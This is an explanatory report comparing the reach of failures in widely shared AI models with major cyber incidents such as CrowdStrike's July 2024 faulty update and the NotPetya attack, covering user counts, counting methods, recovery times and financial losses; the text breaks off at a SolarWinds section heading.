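# How far failures of widely shared AI models reach, compared with major cyber incidents

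## How the reach of a failure is counted

A shared AI model is one that many separate products, organisations or people use at the same time. The company that runs it, its provider, usually sells access through its own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and through an API. An API is an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. People can therefore use a model without knowing it, for example in a bank's help window or in the program that types up a doctor's notes. A single fault in the model can also appear in thousands of products at once.

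For years, single faults in widely used software have affected many users at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The reach of a failure is the number of people or organisations it affects. Arithmetic can show whether a failure of a shared AI model could have greater reach than the largest cyber incidents, but the figures are less reliable than they look. A failure with greater reach is not necessarily worse, because severity depends on things that this number leaves out.

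### The layers between a data centre and a user

A question typed into a chatbot passes through about five layers of technology, and how far a failure reaches depends a good deal on which layer fails.

The bottom layer is the computing hardware, which consists of the chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. A provider's competitors often depend on the same hardware as the provider. Over the next seven to ten years, Anthropic is due to pay Google about $114.5 billion for cloud computing, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Google makes a rival model, Gemini. All three companies also resell Anthropic's models to their own customers, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according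 to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Chatbots from competing companies may therefore run in the same data centre.

The hardware runs the model, which is a very large file of numbers set during training. A provider keeps many copies of this file running in many places. A fire in one data centre takes out only the copies there, but a flaw in the model is present in every copy, so it can reach everyone whose requests go to that version.

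Users reach the copies of the model through the serving system, the software that checks their accounts, finds a free copy, passes the request on and returns the answer. When this system fails, the model is intact but users can't reach it. The provider's own apps and its API customers both depend on the serving system, though not always on the same parts, so an app can go down while the API stays up.

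Connecting software comes next. This is the libraries and gateways that outside developers use to link their programs to an API. Some of these packages link to many providers, so a fault in one can affect customers of several providers on the same day, even while every provider's own systems work normally.

The application is the part a person sees. A fault there affects only that application's users, but some applications, such as ChatGPT, have a very large number of users.

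### Exposed, affected and harmed

News reports of a failure tend to give one number, which may be the number of people exposed, affected or harmed. People are exposed if they could have encountered the failure, affected if they did, and harmed if they lost something because of it.

If a bank's help assistant runs on a shared model and the model goes down for an hour, every customer with access to the assistant is exposed. The affected are the few thousand who open it in that hour, most of whom come back later. One of them is harmed because they were trying to stop a fraudulent payment and ran out of time. The counts might be two million exposed, three thousand affected and one harmed, and a headline could accurately use any of them. People outside the company can often count only the exposed, which is the largest and least informative number.

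Comparison is harder when the units also differ. Cyber incidents are measured in devices, organisations, stolen records or money, and there is no fixed way to convert these into numbers of people. A crashed computer may be an unused spare laptop or the machine at a small airport's only check-in desk. An organisation may have five employees or fifty thousand. One person may have a dozen records in a leaked database. Monetary figures reflect the size of customers' bills rather than the number of people affected.

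Anthropic's figures show how much the apparent reach of a failure can depend on the unit used to count it. The company disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without splitting them into consumers and businesses, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Just over 11,900 of these customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A fault that hit only those five would affect a negligible share of customers, but they are customers who supply roughly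 a quarter of revenue. The number of people affected could be almost anything, since the five may have a great many users of their own.

### The sum

For people, the basic sum is short:

people affected = people using the service during the failure × share of them who meet the fault

To bring in time, multiply again:

person-hours lost = people affected × hours each was without the service

Suppose 100 million people use a service in a given week, and 10 million of them try to use it during a particular two-hour period on a weekday afternoon. If the service is completely down for those two hours, 100% of the people who try to use it meet the fault, so the outage affects 10 million people. At most 20 million person-hours are lost, and the true figure is lower because most of those people wanted the service for only a few minutes and could wait. Newspapers will probably report that a service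 with 100 million users went down, which is the number of people exposed.

Now suppose that the service stays up but 1% of its answers are wrong. If the errors fall at random, someone who gets *n* answers has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of getting at least one wrong answer. That is 1% for one answer, about 4.9% for five, and about 39.5% for fifty. If each of the 10 million people got five answers over the same two hours, the fault would affect about 490,000 of them.

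A fault like this can easily run for longer than two hours, though, because the service looks healthy. If it runs for a week and all 100 million users get fifty answers each in that time, about 39.5 million of them will encounter it, roughly four times as many as the total outage affected.

Errors may also be concentrated among a few users instead of spread at random. If a faulty machine handles every request from the same 1% of users, all the bad answers go to those users. The error rate is still 1%, but the fault affects 1 million people instead of 39.5 million. So unless the provider also knows who got the bad answers, even an exact error rate leaves the number of people affected uncertain by a factor of about forty.

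For the quiet fault, the person-hours lost are the time people spend noticing a bad answer and getting a good one. Multiplying 39.5 million people by 168 hours would greatly overstate the loss, because nobody was without the service for a week. The week produced 50 million bad answers (100 million people, fifty answers each, 1% of them wrong). At six minutes each, that is 5 million person-hours, a quarter of the time lost to the outage. The quiet fault therefore affected more people than the outage but took up fewer hours. This estimate counts every bad answer as noticed. People who never notice lose no time, but some of them may suffer greater harm.

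### How many people use the models

For real services, the first term in the sum is the hardest to find. The best public figures for Gemini are in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), which covers the latest results of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The latest total for Grok is in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Anthropic publishes no user total for Claude, so its figure is an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

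| Service | Users | Period | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | weekly | company, 2 December 2026 | Mediasat |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | monthly | company, 28 October 2026 | Rijo |
| Claude | about 245 million | monthly | estimate, May 2026 | The News in Data |
| Grok features | about 117 million | monthly | company, 31 March 2026 | EconoTimes |

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four. Company counts and outside estimates also differ. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million, about a quarter lower. Gemini is built into products people already had, including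 Android phones, so its user count depends partly on how much casual contact makes someone a "user".

The Claude figure is seven months old and probably too low by now. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app had 157 million monthly users in August 2026, about 17 times as many as a year earlier. It also counted 111 million unique visitors to Claude's website that month, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. Adding the two would count many people twice. SpaceX does not explain in its filing how it counts Grok use inside the social network X. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, a separate product, has 800,000 paid weekly users, a number that cannot simply be added to the monthly total.

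The calculation requires the number of people using the service during the failure, and a weekly total gives a minimum for an average hour. A week has 168 hours, and each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is present in at least one of them, so the hourly average is at least 7.1 million people. The true figure is surely well above that, since many people use ChatGPT every day, but the weekly total isn't enough to work out how much higher. The same method gives a minimum of only 1.4 million for Gemini, largely because its total is monthly and has to be divided by more hours. A complete one-hour outage of ChatGPT at an ordinary time of day would therefore affect millions of people.

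All of these figures count people who use the provider's own products, and they leave out most use through an API. Alphabet measures API traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Rijo reports that Alphabet's APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, more than four times as many as a year before. Token counts can't be reliably converted into a number of people, because one program working through a company's archives can use more tokens overnight than a person does in months of chatting. User counts leave out an especially large part of Anthropic's use, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use.

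### A public tally and its limits

The AI Incident Tracker, part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, is the closest thing to a running public count of how many people AI failures reach. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that anyone can add to. A language model sorts each report by cause and type of risk, and grades the severity of the harm in 13 categories. The repository's site currently has a preset filter for "severe or catastrophic" harm, which starts at level 4 of the severity scale.

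An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, also counted people, but recorded only whether the number harmed or exposed to risk passed 1,000 or 1 million. It showed a sharp rise during 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people.

That rise is hard to interpret because some of it may come from audience growth alone. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so the same fault would expose three times as many people without being any worse. The upper step also no longer separates incidents at the largest services. A fault that only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users could meet exposes 1.2 million people, which puts it in the same class as a fault that every user could meet.

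The MIT AI Risk Repository acknowledges other limits of the tracker. Reporting is voluntary, so the sample is skewed towards what people choose to report, and the reports vary in depth. The language model's output matches the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts match each other, but it still contains errors. The project advises treating its trends as indicative.

Merging it with other collections would not solve the problem either. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, pooled 9,705 media articles from three collections of AI incidents and found that each collection had its own definitions of harm, risk and incident. The collections also depend on press coverage, which includes an hour of failures at a famous chatbot but may miss a month of slightly wrong answers in an insurer's claims software.

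### Why reach is not yet systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure, or several linked ones, stops a whole sector or society from working normally. The idea comes from banking. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system, and economists wanted a term for the breakdown of the whole system rather than a part of it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. It identifies four dimensions: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual losses, harm that may be impossible to reverse, and failures that cascade from one part of a system to the next.

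Reach measures scale and very little else, though the EU's AI Act lists it among the grounds for treating a risk as systemic. Hacker and colleagues regard the failure of a single, widely adopted model as one way systemic risk can arise, but their example is a model that underlies hundreds of applications, so that one bias in it distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The harm in that case comes at least as much from the model's position beneath other applications as from the number of people who use it.

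Duration affects how serious a failure is, but a total in person-hours doesn't show it. Twenty million person-hours can mean 10 million people without a service for two hours, or about 119,000 people without it for a week. These outages may be equally tolerable if the service is a chatbot, but if it fills prescriptions, two hours without it is a nuisance and a week is an emergency.

The reach of a failure also depends on whether people have a fallback, meaning another model, another provider or a manual procedure. More than 80% of chatbot users actively use just one, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia in Big Technology. This probably overstates how dependent individuals are, since they can open a rival's website in a minute or two. Switching is harder for a company whose software sends every request to one API, because another model may answer in a different format or to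 a different standard, and someone has to test it first. The fallback also needs to be independent of the service it replaces, because a second provider that rents space in the same data centre as the first may fail at the same time.

A failure that displaces enough users at once can cause a second failure elsewhere. A rival service can easily absorb a few thousand extra users, but tens of millions arriving within the same ten minutes may overload it.

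Finally, the number of people affected does not reflect how much the interrupted task matters. A student who cannot get help with an essay and a dispatcher who cannot route an ambulance each count as one person. Some tasks can be interrupted with little harm but suffer badly from an unnoticed error. A hospital that loses its note-taking software for an afternoon can go back to typing. But if the software has been writing the wrong dose into one note in a hundred for a month, switching it off does not help the patients who have already taken the drug.

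## CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, shortly after 04:00 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file meant to help detect a possible new kind of attack. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals could not open patient records. CrowdStrike had made a mistake in the file and sent it to customers everywhere at once; no attacker was involved.

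CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, is a program that companies install on their computers to detect and block break-ins. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on each computer. New versions of the sensor contain code. CrowdStrike tried these on its own computers first, then released them to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates called Rapid Response Content contain only rules for what behaviour the existing sensor should look for. CrowdStrike relied mainly on an automatic checker to test these and did not release them in stages. Customers could not delay them, even if they had chosen to stay on an older version of the sensor.

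### How the file crashed Windows

The fault dates from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor became able to monitor named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition file allowed each rule to test up to 21 inputs, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to this mismatch.

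The flaw did no damage for almost five months because the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April all had a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read that input.

Several checks could have caught the error. The tools that built the sensor did not compare the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code. The automated tests used twelve fixed cases, every one with a wildcard in the 21st position, and the stress test in March used a rule that matched any value. The automatic checker compared new rules with the definition, which listed 21 inputs, so a rule that used all 21 looked valid. The sensor had no safeguard against reading past the end of its list. These defences were far from independent, because the tests shared the same gap and the checker relied on the same wrong number that had caused the problem. CrowdStrike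 was also reassured by the four earlier rules, which had worked only because they never used the faulty part.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which checked the 21st input for a particular value. The sensor's list held only 20 inputs. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor read past the end of the list, treated the contents of that memory as an address, and tried to read from that address, which was not valid.

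An error like this in an ordinary program closes only that program, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed the fault from crash reports and explained why security companies accept this risk. A program in the kernel can monitor everything that happens on the computer, is hard for an intruder to switch off, and can start early enough to catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs do.

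Computers crashed again when restarted because the sensor had saved the faulty file to disk, and CrowdStrike's driver, which loads early in startup, loaded the same file again. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* reports more than 4 million crashes on more than 2 million machines that day, or roughly two per machine. Those figures cover only customers who share crash reports with Microsoft.

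### Time to stop the fault and time to recover

CrowdStrike replaced the file with a good version at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing the bad one, and computers that came online later were safe. Those 78 minutes were the time to stop the fault. The time to recover, meaning how long the machines already hit took to work again, was much longer, because a computer that crashed during startup often could not stay up long enough to download the good version.

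Some machines downloaded the corrected file before they could crash again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart affected machines to give them that chance, preferably with a network cable, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to delete the faulty file by hand, and on an encrypted disk they might first need that machine's recovery key. For a cloud server, an administrator could detach its virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back. CrowdStrike did not introduce automated repair until 22 July.

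Delta Air Lines' chief executive said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers manually (RTTNews, *Delta Air Reportedly Expects CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $500 Mln*, 2024). Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024). Assuming fifteen minutes per machine, repairing even half of the 8.5 million affected computers by hand would take more than a million hours of labour.

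By the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. That was almost eleven days after the release, about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file. Since the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, 99% is close to a full recovery.

The 97% figure covers all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so the recovery rate among crashed machines was lower. If a quarter of all sensors had crashed, for example, the 3% still missing on 24 July, five days later, would be about 12% of the crashed machines. CrowdStrike's reports on the incident do not give the number of sensors, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual share.

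Restoring a company's computers did not always restore its operations. OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024), an analysis by a flight-data company, found that United and American were back to near normal over the weekend while Delta was still cancelling about 1,500 flights a day. The outage had disrupted the system Delta uses to match crews with planes, and a day of cancellations leaves many crews and planes in the wrong city.

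### Under 1% of Windows machines

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but does not explain how Microsoft reached that figure. By share, this was a small event. Muffett, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, points out that the Internet Worm of 1988 disabled up to 10% of computers connected to the internet, although that was only about 6,000 machines.

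The faulty update could affect Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during the 78 minutes. It was just after midnight on the east coast of the United States, so many American office computers were probably switched off and unaffected, while servers and the machines in hospitals and airports, which have to run all night, were hit. The timing may therefore have reduced the number of crashes but concentrated them among the computers that people could least do without.

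Microsoft attributes the damage to the use of CrowdStrike by large organisations that run many critical services. The insurance and monitoring firm Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the outage hit 125 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. These included all six airlines on the list, about three quarters of the health and banking companies and 43% of the retailers and wholesalers. Parametrix's estimates of the average loss range from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline.

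The software's level of access also mattered. If the same error had closed only an ordinary program on the 8.5 million computers, they would have lost some protection for a while, but people could still have used them for tasks such as checking in passengers.

### Flights and hospitals

DW's *CrowdStrike outage* reports an early count by the aviation analysts Cirium of more than 5,000 cancelled flights out of more than 110,000 scheduled, around 4.5%. This running total left out most of Delta's cancellations, which reached about 7,000 over several days, according to Fortune (2024).

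Comparing whole months gives a larger number, about 13,000. Cirium recorded 66,430 cancellations worldwide in July and 53,407 in June, Airport Technology reports. The difference includes cancellations during the slow recovery, but also any caused by storms or strikes that made July different from June. OAG suspected that weather was contributing to the rising cancellations in Atlanta that weekend. The outage's total is probably between the earlier, smaller figure and 13,000. At an assumed 150 passengers per flight, Delta's cancellations alone would have disrupted about a million passenger journeys.

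Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) carefully measured the effect on American hospitals from outside in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They were already scanning the hospitals' internet connections every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment. They looked for a drop of at least two standard deviations, compared with the previous two weeks, in the number of a hospital's internet addresses that responded. They also looked for a lack of response from the interface through which hospitals exchange patient records.

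On 19 July the researchers detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34%. Address scans alone detected 460 of these, the records interface alone detected 206, and both methods detected 93. The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services one by one and classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, medical imaging and the portals where staff read patients' records. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages and software still in testing, or impossible to identify.

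The evidence is stronger for the records interface than for the addresses. Interface failures rose to 128 that day, from an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks, so ordinary faults can explain very few of them. The paper has no comparable baseline for the address scans, and a threshold of two standard deviations will flag some hospitals on a normal day. The sample is also mostly hospitals that use Epic, a brand of patient-record software, and cloud-hosted services were harder to see.

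Recovery was usually quick. Organisations whose records interface failed were without it for a median of 5.1 hours. Of the hospitals that the address scans flagged, 58.1% appear to have recovered within six hours, while 7.8% took more than two days. What happened to patients during the outages is unknown. A scan can detect that a monitoring system has stopped answering, but staff may have kept it working inside the building. Tully and colleagues also had no data on patients' health, so of the three counts, their study provides good evidence for hospitals affected but none for patients harmed.

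### Total and insured losses

Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. People often cite this figure as the cost of the whole outage. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such interruptions, published the estimate five days after the update, using its own monitoring of online services and its models of what an interruption costs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion.

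Delta told regulators that it expected to lose $380 million in revenue and to spend $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. The total of $550 million is nearly two thirds of the $860 million Parametrix estimated for all six airlines. Delta and its affiliates also made up two thirds of worldwide cancellations from 19 to 21 July, so Parametrix's airline estimate is at least plausible.

Insurers were liable for much less. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, and the rating agency Fitch, quoted by Claims Journal (2024), also published estimates while repairs were still under way.

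| Loss estimated | Amount | Covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total direct loss | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 except Microsoft | Parametrix |
| Insured loss | $540 million to $1.08 billion | cyber policies of the same companies | Parametrix |
| Insured loss | $400 million to $1.5 billion | standalone cyber policies worldwide | CyberCube |
| Insured loss | mid to high single-digit billions | several kinds of insurance worldwide, including travel | Fitch, in Claims Journal |

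Fitch included more kinds of insurance, which explains part of the gap, but its estimate now looks too high. Almost a year later, people in cyber insurance told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). CyberCube had classed the outage as an event to expect once every two to six years. CyberCube's one-in-200-year scenario would cost insurers 234% of their annual premiums, or about $35 billion.

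Companies could lose a lot and still have small insurance claims, though. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of four to twelve hours, and many companies were running again by then, according to CFO Brew's *Insured losses from CrowdStrike outage likely minimal* (2024). A five-hour outage can make a hospital cancel a day's operations and lead to no payment at all. Some policies also gave limited cover because the outage was not an attack. Companies that want to recover their uninsured losses have to do so from CrowdStrike, whose standard contracts limit its liability. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia allowed its negligence claim to proceed.

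### Was concentration to blame?

Davies (2024) argues in *CrowdStrike Outage Is Another Warning for Banks* that the outage showed the danger of letting a few dominant suppliers provide critical services to a whole industry. China's major airlines provide something close to a natural experiment that supports this view. They did not use CrowdStrike, and OAG found that their cancellations that weekend were near their usual level.

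The Chinese airlines avoided this failure because they used a different supplier. They aren't necessarily safer in general, since a bad update to whatever they use instead could ground them too. Suppose ten companies had split CrowdStrike's customers equally, and each made mistakes like this as often as CrowdStrike does. Each mistake would crash a tenth as many machines, but there would be ten times as many mistakes, so the long-run number of crashes would be the same. Fewer machines would crash at once, though, which would help because passengers can rebook if one airline stops but not if they all do, and repair staff can only be in one place at a time.

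CrowdStrike replies that customers are safer when they share a defender. It says its protection relies on speed and on the experience of tens of thousands of organisations. An attack on one customer can become a rule that protects all the others, and the faster the rule goes out, the fewer customers the attacker reaches. Ten smaller companies would each see fewer attacks unless they shared what they found. The argument is reasonable, but CrowdStrike has an obvious interest in making it and doesn't estimate how many break-ins the shared defence prevents, so the benefit can't be weighed against the $5.4 billion.

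The need for speed is a weak defence of this particular release. The July rules were for gathering data on attack methods that CrowdStrike called "possible", using a feature that had been in place since February. Holding them back for a day would have done customers little harm. It makes sense to release some rules faster than others, because a day's delay could do serious harm when an attack is already spreading.

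The machines failed at the same time because CrowdStrike sent an untried file to every eligible machine at once. Concentration made a very large failure possible, but a slower release of the same bad rule to the same customers could have been stopped after a small fraction of the crashes.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike now releases each new rule first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step, it waits and checks data from the machines before moving to the next ring or withdrawing the rule. If the first ring had held 1% of the 8.5 million computers, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the July file would have crashed 85,000 machines. Customers can also decide when and where rule updates reach their computers, which they could previously do only for new versions of the sensor.

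Releasing an update in stages works well against a fault like this one because a crash is immediate and obvious. It protects less well against a fault that takes longer to notice, such as an AI model update that makes the model's answers slightly worse.

The company also corrected the number of inputs, added a safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and began testing each field with something other than a wildcard. It now tests every new rule before release, not just the first of each type, as before. It also hired two outside firms to review its code.

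The sensor still runs partly in the kernel. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only a minimal part there and read update files in an ordinary program, which Windows can restart if it fails. Under that design, the July file would probably have crashed part of Falcon but left the computer running. In its August 2024 analysis, CrowdStrike agreed to work with Microsoft on moving more functions out of the kernel, but said significant work remained before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

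## Three cyberattacks counted in money, organisations and people: NotPetya, SolarWinds and Change Healthcare

CrowdStrike's outage was an accident, but attackers have also reached many organisations at once by deliberately corrupting software or a service that those organisations all rely on. This is called a supply-chain compromise. NotPetya in 2017 and the SolarWinds attack in 2020 both began with corrupted business software. In 2024, criminals disabled Change Healthcare and stole records from it. The company passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers.

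The best count of the damage is in money for NotPetya, in organisations for SolarWinds and in people for Change Healthcare, but each count leaves out much of it.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. The attackers had planted a backdoor, or hidden entry point, in the program (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). NotPetya infected most companies operating in Ukraine, including the subsidiaries of foreign multinationals, and spread through the subsidiaries' networks to their parent companies.

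NotPetya used two tools to spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, got it into Windows computers that lacked a recent security update. Mimikatz found administrators' passwords in the memory of infected computers. Microsoft had released the update before the attack. But NotPetya could infect one computer that lacked it and use the passwords found there to log in to computers that had it, so a company that had updated 99% of its machines could still lose most of them.

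CrowdStrike stopped its faulty file from reaching more computers by replacing it at the source. Nobody could do that with NotPetya, because infected computers were spreading it to others.

NotPetya encrypted its victims' data and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes, so paying could not recover the data and companies had to rebuild their systems. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. Its volume fell by only about 20% in that time, because staff handled the rest by hand. They used paper at its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey, where the computers, phones and gates had stopped working.

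### What NotPetya cost

In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but put the damage only at "billions of dollars". *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman, 2020) attributes a widely cited total of $10 billion to the insurance industry's leading loss-estimation service. In *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, Johansmeyer disputes that NotPetya was the costliest attack ever. He accepts that it was much bigger than any other of its decade, but puts the losses from all cyber catastrophes over 25 years at $300 billion, about 30 times the $10 billion total for NotPetya.

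The most reliable figures are those that companies reported themselves. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had infected, and found eight listed companies with the data needed for their study.

| Company | Business | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | medicines | $670 million | could not fill some orders, including for vaccines |
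| FedEx | parcels | $400 million | European subsidiary still partly manual six weeks later |
| Maersk | shipping | $300 million | ports and bookings disrupted |
| Mondelez | food | $180 million | $84 million of this went on investigating and restoring computers |
| Reckitt Benckiser | consumer goods | $117 million | production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance | speech software | $92 million | hospitals lost its dictation and transcription service |
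| Beiersdorf | skin care | $43 million | €35 million of sales slipped into the next quarter |
| WPP | advertising | $15 million | systems not fully integrated, which limited the damage |

The total is about $1.8 billion, but the figures depend on who is counting and why. Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) gave the company's first public estimate, $200 million to $300 million, and the table uses the top of that range. Merck's reported cost covers 2017, but the company later claimed at least $1.3 billion from its insurers, nearly twice that cost. Beiersdorf's €35 million is the value of delayed sales, and delaying sales costs a company much less than losing them.

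Most of the damage was uninsured. Bateman puts insured losses at about $3 billion, of which $2.7 billion fell under policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyberattacks, and only $0.3 billion under policies written for cyber risks. Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded hostile acts by governments. An insurer's count of losses from an attack can therefore depend on a legal argument about who was behind it.

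It is also unclear how much of the damage was in Ukraine. The security company ESET put Ukraine's share at 80%, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If that meant 80% of $10 billion, the rest of the world would have lost $2 billion, which is less than the insured losses alone and barely more than the total for the eight companies in the table. ESET was probably measuring something other than money, such as infected computers, or else $10 billion is too low.

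Financial losses also don't measure harm to people who weren't customers of a large company. A postponed operation may cost a hospital a few thousand dollars but do the patient much greater harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* describes NotPetya's effect on Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and 78 smaller sites. Staff lost access to patients' histories and laboratory records. They couldn't use critical computer systems, including those for surgery, radiology and cardiology, for about a week, or administrative systems for almost a month.

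The FBI's ransomware figures are even narrower because they leave out lost business, time and wages, according to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office. For 2021 they came to $49.2 million from 3,729 reported incidents, about half of what NotPetya cost Nuance alone.

### Losses passed on to customers

A company that depends on Maersk can lose money when Maersk's computers fail, even if its own computers still work. Crosignani and colleagues set out to measure these indirect losses, which matter for any service that other businesses rely on.

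They used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They then compared how the customers' profits changed after the attack with how profits changed at similar firms that did not buy from the eight:

effect = change in profit at customers − change in profit at similar firms

Suppose two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, and one ships with Maersk while the other uses Evergreen, a line that NotPetya did not infect. If profits fall more at the first than at the second, the difference is an estimate of what Maersk's failure cost its customer. The full comparison covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, matched by industry, country, size and year. It measured profit before interest and tax as a share of assets.

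The customers' profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the similar firms, or about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. Four other ways of choosing the comparison firms gave drops of 1.0 to 1.5 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, but the design is good. Whether a customer's shipping company had an infected subsidiary in Ukraine probably had little to do with how well the customer was run, and the two groups' profits had followed similar paths before the attack. If some of the comparison firms bought from infected private companies that never reported the infection, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

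Profits fell by 2.9 points at customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the infected company, but did not fall at those with five or more. This is some of the best evidence that a fallback reduces the damage from a supplier's failure. It isn't quite proof, because firms with many suppliers may differ in other ways, and the benefit depends on the other suppliers continuing to work.

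The losses seem to have spread no further than the infected companies' direct customers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in profits among the infected companies' suppliers or among the customers' own customers. The direct customers ran down their cash and drew more on bank credit lines, but they did not noticeably cut jobs or investment. The timing helped, because the economy was growing and banks were willing to lend. In a financial crisis, the same shock might have spread further.

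Many customers also changed suppliers. Within six months they had 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the relevant industry than comparable firms. During 2018 they became more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them, apparently after a new one was in place.

The study's best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the eight companies. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, kept the fourfold figure. That multiple is a rough guess and weaker than the rest of the study, including its well-supported finding that customers lost money. The customers had combined assets of roughly $9 trillion, so a fall in profits equal to 1.3% of assets would come to more than $100 billion a year, whereas $7.3 billion is about what a 1.3% cut in their profits would come to. The larger sum isn't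 believable either, because most of those assets belong to a few very large firms, and an average that counts every firm equally may not describe them.

The study leaves out private companies, government agencies and hospitals, as well as Ukraine and Russia, where many of the victims were. It also suggests that the $10 billion total includes few, if any, of the losses passed on to customers. If the total included them all, the eight companies and their customers would account for $9.1 billion, leaving only $0.9 billion for everyone else.

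### SolarWinds: 18,000 exposed, fewer than 100 hacked

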